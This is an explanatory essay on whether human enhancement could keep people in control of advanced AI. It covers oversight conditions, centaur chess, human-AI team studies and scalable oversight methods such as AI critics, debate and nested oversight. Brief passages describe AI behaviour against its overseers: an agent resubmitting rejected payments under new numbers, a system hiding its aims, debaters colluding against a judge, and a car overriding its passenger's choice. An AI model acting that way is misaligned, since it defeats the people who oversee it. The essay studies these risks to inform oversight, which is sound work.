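# Would enhanced humans stay in control of advanced AI?

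## What control requires, and what enhancement could change

In the debate over advanced artificial intelligence, human enhancement means raising a person's mental abilities above their usual level with tools, implants, genetics or brain emulation (a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would). Some writers call it augmentation or intelligence amplification. Advocates have medical and commercial reasons for it, and some also propose it as a way to keep humans in charge of AI. They argue that if AI systems are going to become more capable than the people who supervise them, perhaps those people should become more capable too. Critics answer that an enhanced human would still be slower than the machine, could still be misled by it, or might not act in everyone else's interests.

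An advanced AI system might stay safe because of alignment, meaning that it pursues the aims its makers or users intend. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses an economics term for this, the principal-agent problem, in which humans (the principal) want the AI (their agent) to act in their interests. The system might also stay safe because of oversight, where a person (the overseer) watches it and corrects or stops it when it goes wrong. The overseer has effective control if their decisions change what the system does and rest on an adequate understanding of it. Control is only nominal if the overseer formally decides but in practice approves whatever the system proposes. Both kinds of control can produce the same signatures and approval logs.

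The argument for enhancement concerns oversight first of all. In its strongest form it runs roughly as follows, though this is a reconstruction and not any one advocate's wording:

1. Oversight fails when the system outruns the overseer. Once the capability gap (how much more able the system is than the person) grows wide enough, the person cannot tell good actions from bad ones in time to intervene.
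2. People can become more capable, and perhaps much more capable than anyone now alive.
3. A more capable overseer faces a smaller gap. They need not match the system at everything, only understand its work well enough to judge it.
4. So enhancement can restore control that ordinary humans would lose.

The argument is attractive partly because an enhanced human overseer already has human motives, whereas the makers of an AI system have to give it acceptable ones. The argument is also compatible with every other safety measure. I think most critics would agree that its weak point is inferring "in control" from "more capable", since an overseer needs more than ability.

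Pairing people with computers is an old idea (J. C. R. Licklider proposed a "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960), but its link to superhuman machines owes a lot to *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote for a NASA symposium. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and named several routes to it, including biological improvement of the brain and computer interfaces so intimate that their users would count as superhuman. He called the human route "intelligence amplification" and thought it much easier than pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved." He had hoped to find "clearly safer approaches" but was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would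 create a sinister elite, and Vinge himself worried that, because humans have an evolved habit of deadly competition, a mind built from scratch might turn out more benign than an amplified human one.

### How oversight fails already

There is reason to think that human oversight fails well before AI reaches superintelligence, the point at which a system far exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental work. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes two familiar problems. People who supervise a reliable system for a long time become less attentive and less sensitive to abnormal signals. They also show automation bias, trusting the machine's decision even when the evidence contradicts it. Both problems can arise with a machine less intelligent than its supervisor, as long as it is usually right.

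*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds a more worrying mechanism. It argues that using AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, weakens the abilities oversight depends on, such as situational awareness, critical judgement and domain skill. Users then approve plans they have not meaningfully reviewed. If that is right, the gap widens as AI improves and human abilities decline. This is a problem for anyone who counts AI assistance as enhancement, because the same tool could increase what a person produces and reduce what they can check.

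Limiting the machine can also close the gap. *Human-controllable AI* suggests that developers may have to reduce the speed or scope of a system's autonomous decisions until human supervisors can keep up. This is cheaper than re-engineering the supervisor, and it seems the obvious choice for a factory or a hospital. The standard reply, found in Vinge's essay, is that each advance in automation brings such a compelling economic and military advantage that forbidding it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. The value of enhancement as a safety measure therefore depends partly on whether anyone can slow the machines down.

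### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that a human overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. To see what each condition involves, suppose a small firm lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, and a bookkeeper has to approve each payment before it goes out.

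Causal power is the power to establish "a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world." The bookkeeper has it if her Reject button holds the money, but not if the bank has already sent the transfer or the agent resubmits a rejected invoice under new numbers until it goes through. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for options that only seem to let a person influence the system. An unattractive option still counts as real. If she can freeze the whole account, she has causal power even if doing so means paying the staff late.

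For epistemic access, she needs "sufficient knowledge" of the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what would happen if she stepped in. She needs to see the invoice and the supplier's usual bank details, and to know that those details changed last week, but she doesn't need to know how the agent's model works. If she sees only the agent's one-line summary, her knowledge is limited by how accurate and complete that summary is.

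Self-control, in this account, means being able to choose any available course of action and follow through. After three hundred correct payments in a row, it is hard to check the next one properly. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Exhaustion and lack of sleep have the same effect.

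Fitting intentions are harder to see from outside. The overseer has to want to reduce the risks, with due regard for everyone the system affects. A bookkeeper whose bonus depends on an empty queue has a conflict of interest, and taking kickbacks from a supplier is worse. The paper's own example is a racist who oversees a university's admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Such a person may have all the power, knowledge and self-control the job requires. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of the overseer's job, says that designers may be unable to keep out people with ill intent, but that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

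According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so they define effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. What overseers feel may differ from what they know, but the results suggest that better information helps overseers less when they can't use it to affect the outcome.

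All of this also has to happen quickly enough. Sterz and colleagues say that time pressure undermines causal power and epistemic access, but they don't make speed a separate condition. It deserves more prominence with advanced AI. If the agent submits forty payments a minute, the bookkeeper has a second and a half to check each one. Reading twice as fast would give her the equivalent of three seconds. Vinge imagined a far more extreme case, a mind locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than it does. At that ratio, one minute of checking by the master lasts nearly two years for the prisoner. Doubling the master's speed would cut that to about one year, which would help the master little.

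### Which conditions a better mind would improve

Sterz and colleagues mention cognitive ability as a factor that a discussion of overseers could cover, but they do not analyze its effects. The closest factor they assess is domain expertise, which they say helps with epistemic access and sometimes with causal power. They deliberately leave competence out of the definition. Competence makes a person more likely to meet the conditions, and an incompetent person may be unable to meet them, but competence alone does not satisfy any of them.

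Whether an enhancement helps people keep control should depend on which condition for control was failing and whether the enhancement improves it. A bookkeeper with a better memory and quicker reasoning would notice more odd invoices. She might also stay alert longer, if the enhancement improved her attention, and she might find a way to stop a payment that nobody had shown her. But pressing a disconnected button would still do nothing, however smart she was. Higher intelligence also wouldn't remove a conflict of interest, and if she were taking kickbacks, it could help her hide them.

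Enhancement would also leave in place one limit on what people can know about an AI, though this limit is less damaging than it first sounds. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm humans. If such a procedure existed, we could use it to find out whether any program T stops on any input I. We would build a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation, and then does something harmful. The new program would harm humans exactly when T stops. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide whether a program stops for all programs (the "halting problem"), so the harm-checking procedure cannot exist either. The result also applies to an enhanced mind, provided that the mind still works by steps a computer could in principle carry out.

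But the theorem is about all possible programs at once. A real overseer judges particular actions by a particular system, and can refuse any they are unable to check. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude that policy by definition, since they require a control strategy to allow harmless actions as well as block harmful ones. Their proof therefore doesn't apply to an overseer who is willing to lose some useful work. A more able overseer can check more actions, and so has to refuse fewer.

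European law addresses the same problem by setting requirements for the AI system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk AI systems to reach their users in a form that lets the assigned overseers understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. That duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that the Parliament has since updated, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Sterz and colleagues compared their conditions with the 2024 text and found close matches for power, knowledge and self-control, but little direct equivalent of fitting intentions.

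### Brain technology and Bostrom's "augmentation"

People often discuss three different proposals for brain implants as if they were one. All three use a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both.

Engineers could use such a device for enhancement, giving a person new senses or better memory and reasoning while keeping them separate from the AI they oversee. They could instead aim at a merge, joining a person and an AI system so closely that the two think or act as one. Elon Musk has given this as the purpose of Neuralink, his implant company. After a merge, it would no longer be obvious who oversees whom. Or engineers could use the device only to collect data for alignment. A person rating an AI system's answers normally gives a score or a yes or no. A recording of their brain activity might show much more about how they reacted,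 and developers could use it to train the system to follow human judgement more closely. Someone would first have to learn to decode those signals into sentiments, which may be difficult.

The technical demands also differ. Enhancement and merging need a device that both reads from and writes to the brain, and probably large advances in implants. Collecting brain data needs only reading, and sensors worn outside the skull might be enough. But data collection does not change the person's abilities, so its success would not show whether enhanced overseers can keep up with AI.

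*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) models implants, brain organoids (small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory) and a hybrid of the two as additions to the brain that might counter the advance of AI. It compares their limits in processing capacity, the risk to the user's identity, and the risk that the user's consent is no longer authentic. Organoids raise the concern about identity, implants raise the concern about consent, and the hybrid balances the two. These results come from a model and a scenario analysis, so they show possible trade-offs but not the size of either risk. The concern about consent is important for control because, if a device can shape what its user agrees to, it threatens the user's self-control even as it improves their knowledge.

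The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "augmentation" in another sense. In *Superintelligence* (2014), it is one of four ways of giving a superintelligent system acceptable motives. Developers could write the motives in directly, restrict the system's goals to a narrow domain, or give it a procedure for working out what is right. With augmentation, they would start from a mind whose motives are already acceptable, which could be a person or a group of people, and increase its intelligence until it is superintelligent. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives brain emulations as the example because they are likely to have human desires, "at least at the start".

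On this plan the former human is the system, so nobody outside it is in a position to correct it. It would have great causal power and knowledge, and everyone else would depend on its intentions. John Danaher writes in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) that this "leaves a lot to be desired" as a solution to the control problem. Repeated increases in intelligence could magnify the original person's biases, so one might welcome a superintelligent Florence Nightingale but dread a superintelligent Hitler. Even a kind person might change along the way, and Danaher imagines one who concludes through reasoning that human annihilation is the morally best outcome. A participant in the reading group argued that since brain injuries can alter character dramatically, added abilities might also upset mental control.

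People also cannot choose augmentation once they have a superintelligent machine. Danaher explains that if augmentation is the only route to superintelligence, it is the only way to select the superintelligence's motives, but if superintelligence comes from building AI, augmentation is unavailable.

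## Chess teams and the point at which the human stops helping

In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a rough log of the hours he regarded as work. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He looked things up, plotted graphs and converted other people's measurements into a common form. Once he calculated for several hours to make six experiments comparable, then needed only a few seconds to get the answer he wanted. He concluded that machines could do most of this preparatory work better than people.

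Licklider proposed dividing the work accordingly. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge what the machine produced. They would also handle very unlikely situations, which together come up too often to ignore. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and make basic evaluations of suggested actions. He contrasted this partnership with "humanly extended machines", systems that designers had meant to automate fully but that still need operators for the tasks that proved infeasible to automate. An overseer who clicks through approvals all day is probably closer to the second arrangement.

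Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. Before then he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own until 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

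### Chess as the longest test

People have tested this idea in chess for longer than in almost any other activity, and the results are unusually clear. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, wanted to see what would happen if humans and computers played as partners. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes the aim as "a synthesis of the best of man and machine." He called the format Advanced Chess, and each player could consult a computer during the game. León, Spain, hosted the first event in 1998. The computer did most of the calculation, which left the players free to plan, much as Licklider had suggested.

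Later "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and machines, and players call a team of both a centaur. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first major freestyle tournament in 2005. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they were rated 1685 and 1398 and used three ordinary computers and four commercial chess programs (engines). In the final they won 2.5 to 1.5 against a grandmaster who had computers and a strong colleague helping him. Some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher. Under the standard rating formula, a player that far behind should score about 0.3% of the points without help.

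The blog post *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes Kasparov's explanation that the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions outweighed the grandmasters' better understanding and other entrants' faster hardware. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, note that centaurs consistently took first place in the eight freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, although engines were by then stronger than any human. They also cite a 2022 study by Krakowski and colleagues, who compared the same players' results in ordinary and freestyle events and found no correspondence between the two sets of results. This is good evidence that a weak player with the right tools can beat a strong player with similar tools.

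It is less clear how much better the teams were than engines alone. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 freestyle performances with about as many engine-only performances from the same years, using a stronger engine from 2013 to evaluate the moves. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often their moves matched the stronger engine's choice, but slightly fewer than half when ranked by average error size. The second result was mostly due to one large set of engine matches played at a slower pace than the freestyle events, so extra thinking time may explain part of the difference.

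In correspondence chess, players have days to consider each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, written just after winning the 32nd world championship, Edwards (2023) gave examples of how a person could once contribute. In one game, the engines of the time favoured castling because it led to an extra pawn, although the resulting endgame was a certain draw. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a winning endgame that was too far ahead for the engines to calculate.

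By the time he wrote, engines built on neural networks had almost eliminated that opportunity. Edwards won the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. In another game from the final, he manoeuvred for 37 moves to get his opponent to push a pawn one square. He then saw that the rest of his plan would take more than fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, enough for his opponent to claim a draw.

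*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that 126 games in the next final ended in draws and that the only ten wins resulted from the sudden death of one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov. Ten people shared the title. The organisers could find only 15 players for the following final instead of the usual 17. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the share of draws at around 98% in many tournaments. Nickel helped to organise a trial of a new scoring system that gives unequal points for a draw when one side finishes with more material.

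The draws support the claim that human ideas almost never decide a top correspondence game any more, but they do not quite establish that the human now adds nothing. They came from games between two teams, so they do not compare a team with an engine alone. If both sides play almost perfectly, no partner of any kind has much room to help. Readers raised this problem in the comments on *Cyborg Periods* (2023), an essay about how AI overtakes people in one field after another. One asked for clear evidence that the human contribution is negligible, and another pointed out that a person can always play the engine's move, so the team need never do worse than the engine. The reply was that more computing power could probably replace whatever the person still contributes.

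Players can still learn from engines outside of games. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, discusses an experiment in which grandmasters studied concepts taken from a superhuman chess system. The researchers chose concepts that did not appear in the record of human play, and the grandmasters performed better after learning them. This enhances a person more fully than consulting an engine does, because the person keeps the ability when the machine is off. Such learning would help an overseer who has to judge alone, but the result does not suggest that the grandmasters caught up with the system.

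### When the machine is the stronger partner

The largest body of evidence outside chess is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

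Compared with people working alone, the combinations did much better (g = 0.64). Compared with whichever partner was better alone, they did worse (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The second average hides a sharp split:

| Stronger partner alone | Combination compared with that partner |
|---|---|
| Human | better, g = 0.46 |
| AI | worse, g = −0.54 |

Two experiments with the same design show the split. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In the second, people classified pictures of birds. People alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer,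 or its confidence, made no significant difference on average.

The AI systems in these experiments are at least three years old, so the averages would probably be different today. If the split by relative strength still holds, though, the combination will do worse than the better partner alone on more tasks as AI improves. The results also varied enormously between experiments, and about 85% of them concerned choices from a fixed set of options. In tasks where people created something, the combination slightly outperformed the better partner, but the gain was not statistically significant. The comparison with the better partner also only matters if using the AI alone is acceptable. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing the combination with unaided humans can be the useful test when law or safety rules out using the AI alone, or when the AI does not share human values.

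Work that Shoresh and Loewenstein presented at a conference in May 2025 helps explain why a weaker partner stops helping. They built chess teams from two programs. Maia, which had learned to imitate human players, stood in for the human. Leela had learned only by playing itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a third program, the manager, chose between them. The team played 1,000 games against another engine.

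With partners of similar strength, Maia alone scored about 40% and Leela 35%. An expert engine in the manager's role raised the team's score to 48%. Even when this manager was strengthened until it would have scored 94% playing alone, the team never got much above 50%. The expert evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, but the weaker programs would be playing it. A manager that had learned from game results which partner to rely on in which positions, without seeing their suggested moves, reached 54%. An "oracle" that could simulate how both partners and the opponent would continue reached 80%.

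The researchers then kept Maia the same and used increasingly strong versions of Leela, against stronger opponents. At the smallest gap in strength between Maia and Leela, the expert and the trained manager each still produced a team that beat Leela alone. At the two larger gaps, neither did. The oracle could still find considerable gains, so Maia still had a few useful moves, but the realistic managers could not identify them.

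This should worry anyone who hopes to restore control by making the overseer better at the task. In this experiment, extra expertise soon stopped helping, and knowledge of the partners' strengths and weaknesses mattered more. However, no real person took part, and the manager could not reject both moves and play its own, though many overseers can do this.

### How often an override has to be right

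A simple calculation shows the same problem. Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and an overseer reviews each one and can reverse it. With only two possible answers, a reversal is correct exactly when the AI was wrong. Each correct reversal adds one right answer and each mistaken one removes one, so the team beats the AI alone only if more than half of the reversals are correct. If the overseer reverses 40 decisions and 24 of those reversals are correct, the team gets 950 + 24 − 16 = 958 decisions right. If only 16 are correct, it gets 942.

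To break even, an overseer has to be right in half of the decisions she reverses. The AI is wrong in only 5% of cases, so if she reversed decisions at random, she would be right one time in twenty. She therefore has to pick out cases where the AI is wrong ten times as often as usual.

Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *d* the share of its errors that the overseer reverses, and *h* the share of its correct decisions that she reverses by mistake. The team's accuracy is *p* + *d*(1 − *p*) − *hp*. She improves on the AI alone only when *h*/*d* is less than (1 − *p*)/*p*. The table applies this condition to an overseer who reverses 60% of the AI's errors.

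| | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 decisions | 50 | 10 |
| Errors she catches | 30 | 6 |
| Mistaken reversals at which the team only ties | 30 | 6 |
| The same, as a share of the AI's correct decisions | 3.2% | 0.6% |

So when the AI improves, the overseer has to become about five times more careful to remain useful, even if she catches the same share of errors. Greater general ability doesn't guarantee that she will be more careful. If she is right 90% of the time and reverses every decision she disagrees with, the team is right 90% of the time, because her answer is always the final one. An enhancement that raised her to 94% would still leave the team worse than the AI alone. A less able overseer who stepped in only when she had good reason to be sure could do better.

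Her task is harder when there are more than two possible answers, because she may notice that the AI is wrong and still choose another wrong answer. She then helps only if her overrides are right more often than the AI would have been in those cases.

Accuracy counts every error equally, which an overseer often shouldn't do. Suppose that letting a bad decision through does nine times as much harm as blocking a good one. Blocking decisions that the AI approved then reduces total harm if more than one in ten of those blocks is correct. A human-AI team can therefore be less accurate than the AI alone and still be the safer choice, provided that somebody is willing to accept the loss of the good decisions it blocks.

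### The bottleneck and the pressure to remove it

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) uses a similar pattern to argue against merging a person with an AI as a way of keeping control. Such a cyborg might have advantages at first, he writes, while the AI adds narrow abilities to a human mind. But the AI keeps improving and the brain does not, so the human becomes "nothing but a bottleneck". Eventually the human drops out of joint control because they cannot keep up and have nothing of value to add to a superintelligence. Yampolskiy allows that this may happen only implicitly, which would leave the person with nominal control.

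One could object that the brain need not stay the same. In a footnote, Yampolskiy grants that genetic enhancement or uploading might address the problem, but he thinks this would replace humanity with essentially a different species. One could also argue that the human still has something to add. The oracle results in the chess experiment showed that the weaker partner added value even in very unequal teams. In practice, though, an employer is unlikely to keep paying for a contribution that nobody can identify in time to use.

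The argument also depends on someone having a reason to remove the human, and competition gives companies one. A commenter on *Cyborg Periods* asks how best to divide $1,000 between human and AI labour. While people are clearly better, all of the money should go to them. In the middle period, the best split includes both, even if prices change a lot. In the last period, all of it should go to AI, because spending any of it on people makes the result worse. A company that still kept its human reviewers then would pay more than a rival that had dismissed its own, and would get slower and perhaps worse work.

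Competitors can agree to leave decisions to humans. Ordinary chess tournaments ban engines, so people still choose the moves, however much better the engines are. But such a ban has to be enforceable. One reader of Nickel's article said that correspondence chess doesn't ban computers because officials could detect their use only by statistical methods. A rule requiring people to review AI decisions could be similarly hard to enforce, since it may be hard to tell whether a reviewer really checked a decision or only pretended to.

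*Cyborg Periods* uses the term "cyborg period" for the middle stage, when human-AI teams beat both unaided people and AI alone. In 2023 the essay placed programming, visual art and trading in this period, and chess and Go in the one after it. The period's length may vary greatly between fields, and some fields might skip it or never leave it. The essay argues that these periods could be pivotal even if brief, because people will have more power than before and will probably make the key decisions about deploying AI during them.

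This suggests a more modest case for enhancement. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, a forum post arguing that humans must themselves become superintelligent, doubts that the available enhancements could keep people level with human-level AI for more than a few weeks or months. Their value would then have to come mainly from helping people make better early decisions, such as those needed to align the first such systems. On this view, enhancement would do much less for control if it arrived after AI had surpassed humans.

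### What chess leaves out

Chess differs from oversight in one way that favours the human. The rules define winning, and both partners in a centaur team play to win, so removing the human changes how well the team plays but not its goal. By contrast, a parent using an engine against a six-year-old might ignore a checkmate in four moves that the engine has found, because the parent's aim is to give the child a close game and a reason to play again. The engine would rate this override as a blunder, but it is the right decision, and the parent doesn't need to be good at chess to make it.

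Yampolskiy gives an example of a machine taking over this role. A passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. A system that takes the command literally stops in the middle of the highway, and one with common sense pulls over to the shoulder. A system that tries to work out what the passenger wants might drive on to the next rest stop. A fourth system doesn't wait for a command, and stops at a gym because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout. Its decision may be correct, and better informed about health than the passenger's would be, but the passenger no longer decides where the car goes.

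The override calculation assumes that everyone agrees what a right answer is. When the overseer is there to supply or defend the goal, her accuracy at the task is the wrong measure of her contribution. The budget comment under *Cyborg Periods* makes a similar exception for people who provide their preferences and feedback, who remain a very valuable part of the system even when AI is well aligned and does all the work better. Chess could never test this part of Licklider's division of labour, in which people set the goals, because the rules of chess already fix the goal.

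In other ways, chess makes the human's job look easier than overseeing an advanced AI would be. A chess engine has no aims of its own to hide from its human partner, but an advanced AI might, which is one reason to oversee it. Anyone can also read the result of a chess game, and a parent can see whether a child is enjoying one. But someone who oversees an AI system doing scientific research may know exactly what the research is for and still need another AI's help to tell whether a given piece of work serves that purpose.

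## Reviewers who use AI to check AI

When people can't judge an AI system's work on their own, they can ask another AI system to help. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight, because the help should improve along with the systems being checked. It is the only proposed way to enhance an overseer that companies already use every day.

Whether an AI assistant enhances its user is debatable. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, distinguish an enhancement, which changes how a person's mind works, from a tool such as a calculator, which gives the right answer without improving the user's arithmetic. They call both "intellectual augmentation" and suspect that near-term AI advice will not count as enhancement. The difference matters when an overseer has to judge alone, perhaps because she has begun to distrust the AI. Similarly, a chess player who has to play without an engine is better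 off having learned from it than having only consulted it.

### How an AI critic helps

Suppose a user asks a model for a program that opens files, but only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The model writes code that checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir", which looks right. A reviewer could use a critic, a second model trained to find faults, as follows:

1. The critic receives the request and the answer.
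2. It quotes the line that checks the path and adds a comment that the check is insecure, because another folder could have a similar name.
3. The reviewer tests the comment. She thinks of a folder called "/safedir2", which would pass the check and shouldn't.
4. She keeps that comment, deletes any that turn out to be wrong, adds problems the critic missed, and decides whether to accept the answer.

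This works because confirming a particular flaw usually takes less skill than finding it. It doesn't help with flaws that the critic never mentions or that the reviewer can't confirm.

The coding example comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, in which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI built a critic called CriticGPT from a GPT-4 model. To measure how many errors it caught, they paid contractors to put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. The contractors then rated critiques without knowing who or what had written them, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings.

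CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers OpenAI was using. The raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language Python and spent about fifty minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, but also because they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. They add that some people could surely beat the models.

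Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than reviewers working alone. These teams were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone, but they reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. The reviewers mostly filtered CriticGPT's comments, often deleting them and less often adding their own. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people add less when the AI is the stronger partner, although these reviewers still added something useful.

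In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that a contractor had already rated "flawless". A person checked each answer in which it reported a problem, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The comparison favours the critic somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers that it had flagged. About three quarters of the critic's reports did not lead to a much lower rating.

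This is now an old result about short pieces of code, and the planted bugs differed from the errors models make naturally. A more recent trial tested AI assistance in medicine, where the software examines a patient rather than another AI's work. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with software that detects polyps, then without it again. With the software, the less experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of procedures, up from 31.9% before. The experienced ones showed no significant change (28.3% before and 26.7% with the software). If oversight works the same way, AI assistance would help the weakest reviewers most and might add little for the specialists who would probably oversee the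 most advanced systems.

### Two AIs arguing before a weaker judge

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 to help a judge reach the right verdict on questions that both debaters understand better than she does.

Suppose the question is whether a 300-page contract lets a supplier raise its prices. One system answers yes and quotes a clause that permits annual increases. The other answers no and quotes a later clause that suspends all increases for three years. The first replies that the suspension covers only one product, and quotes the definition that limits it. The judge now has to read only three short passages. The hope is that a false answer depends on at least one weak step, that an equally capable opponent will find it, and that the judge can assess that step even if she could not have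 found it herself.

For this to work, the debaters must really be trying to beat each other, and Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that advanced systems might cooperate against the judge. Some positions might also be easier to argue for, whether or not they are true. The dispute must also come down to something the judge can settle. According to McAleese and colleagues, most early experiments used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges had not read. Debate helped those judges, but the text of a story can settle an argument about its plot, while an argument about whether a research plan is safe may depend on a prediction that nobody can check yet.

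### Cyborgism

With both critics and debates, the person judges finished work. *Cyborgism*, a February 2023 essay by Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus on the forum LessWrong, proposed instead that alignment researchers steer language models as extensions of their own thinking. They had in mind models that only continue a text, before developers train them to behave as assistants. The researcher writes the start of an argument, has the model generate several continuations, edits the most promising one and generates more from there, choosing the direction at each step.

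Kees and janus preferred this to building automated research assistants because they thought turning models into autonomous agents was dangerous and would give up human agency. They also worried that the same skills could speed up AI development generally. The method is attractive for keeping control because the person makes hundreds of small choices and knows how the final text came about. But she mostly chooses among continuations the model generates, so it could still lead her somewhere she wouldn't have gone alone. The evidence for the method was largely janus's own account of using it.

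### What a somewhat better overseer gains

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight depends on the capability gap. They used Elo ratings, the chess system for predicting results from past games. An overseer with rating *G* beats an opponent with rating *H* with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)). For a given game, each AI model got one rating as the overseer and another as the opponent. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. If two models' general ratings differ by 400 points, voters would prefer the stronger model about ten times out of eleven.

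They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of that size:

| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | check a program for hidden functions | 10.0% |
| Wargames | keep a fictional AI contained in a simulation | 9.4% |

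The figure for Debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. All four figures are also optimistic in that they assume "nested" oversight with the best possible number of steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller gaps between models make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Three steps that each work 80% of the time would all work only 51% of the time. The rates come from lines fitted to the game results, and they fall further as the system gets stronger.

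Engels and colleagues model skill at a particular game as a function of general ability, using a line that is flat at both ends. Below some level of ability, a player is too weak for extra ability to help, as with a toddler at chess. Above a higher level, the player already plays perfectly, so extra ability makes no difference. Between those levels, skill rises in a straight line whose slope varies from game to game.

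The same enhancement could therefore help a lot or not at all. Suppose an overseer in the middle region wins 10% of the time and gains 100 points of general ability. If the slope is 1, her odds improve by a factor of 10^(100/400), or about 1.8, and she wins 16.5% of the time. If the slope is a quarter, she wins only 11.4% of the time. With a slope of 1, she needs about 400 extra points to win half her games. These figures hold only if the system stays the same. If its skill at the game rises by as much as hers, she still wins 10% of the time.

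In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability helped the overseers more than it helped the models they oversaw. In Backdoor Code, it helped the overseen models more, and the overseers barely improved. That is discouraging, since Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to the work that human reviewers now do. But the overseers in these games were AI models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody knows how much a better memory or an implant would raise a person's general ability score. Role-play and small programs are also very different from real oversight.

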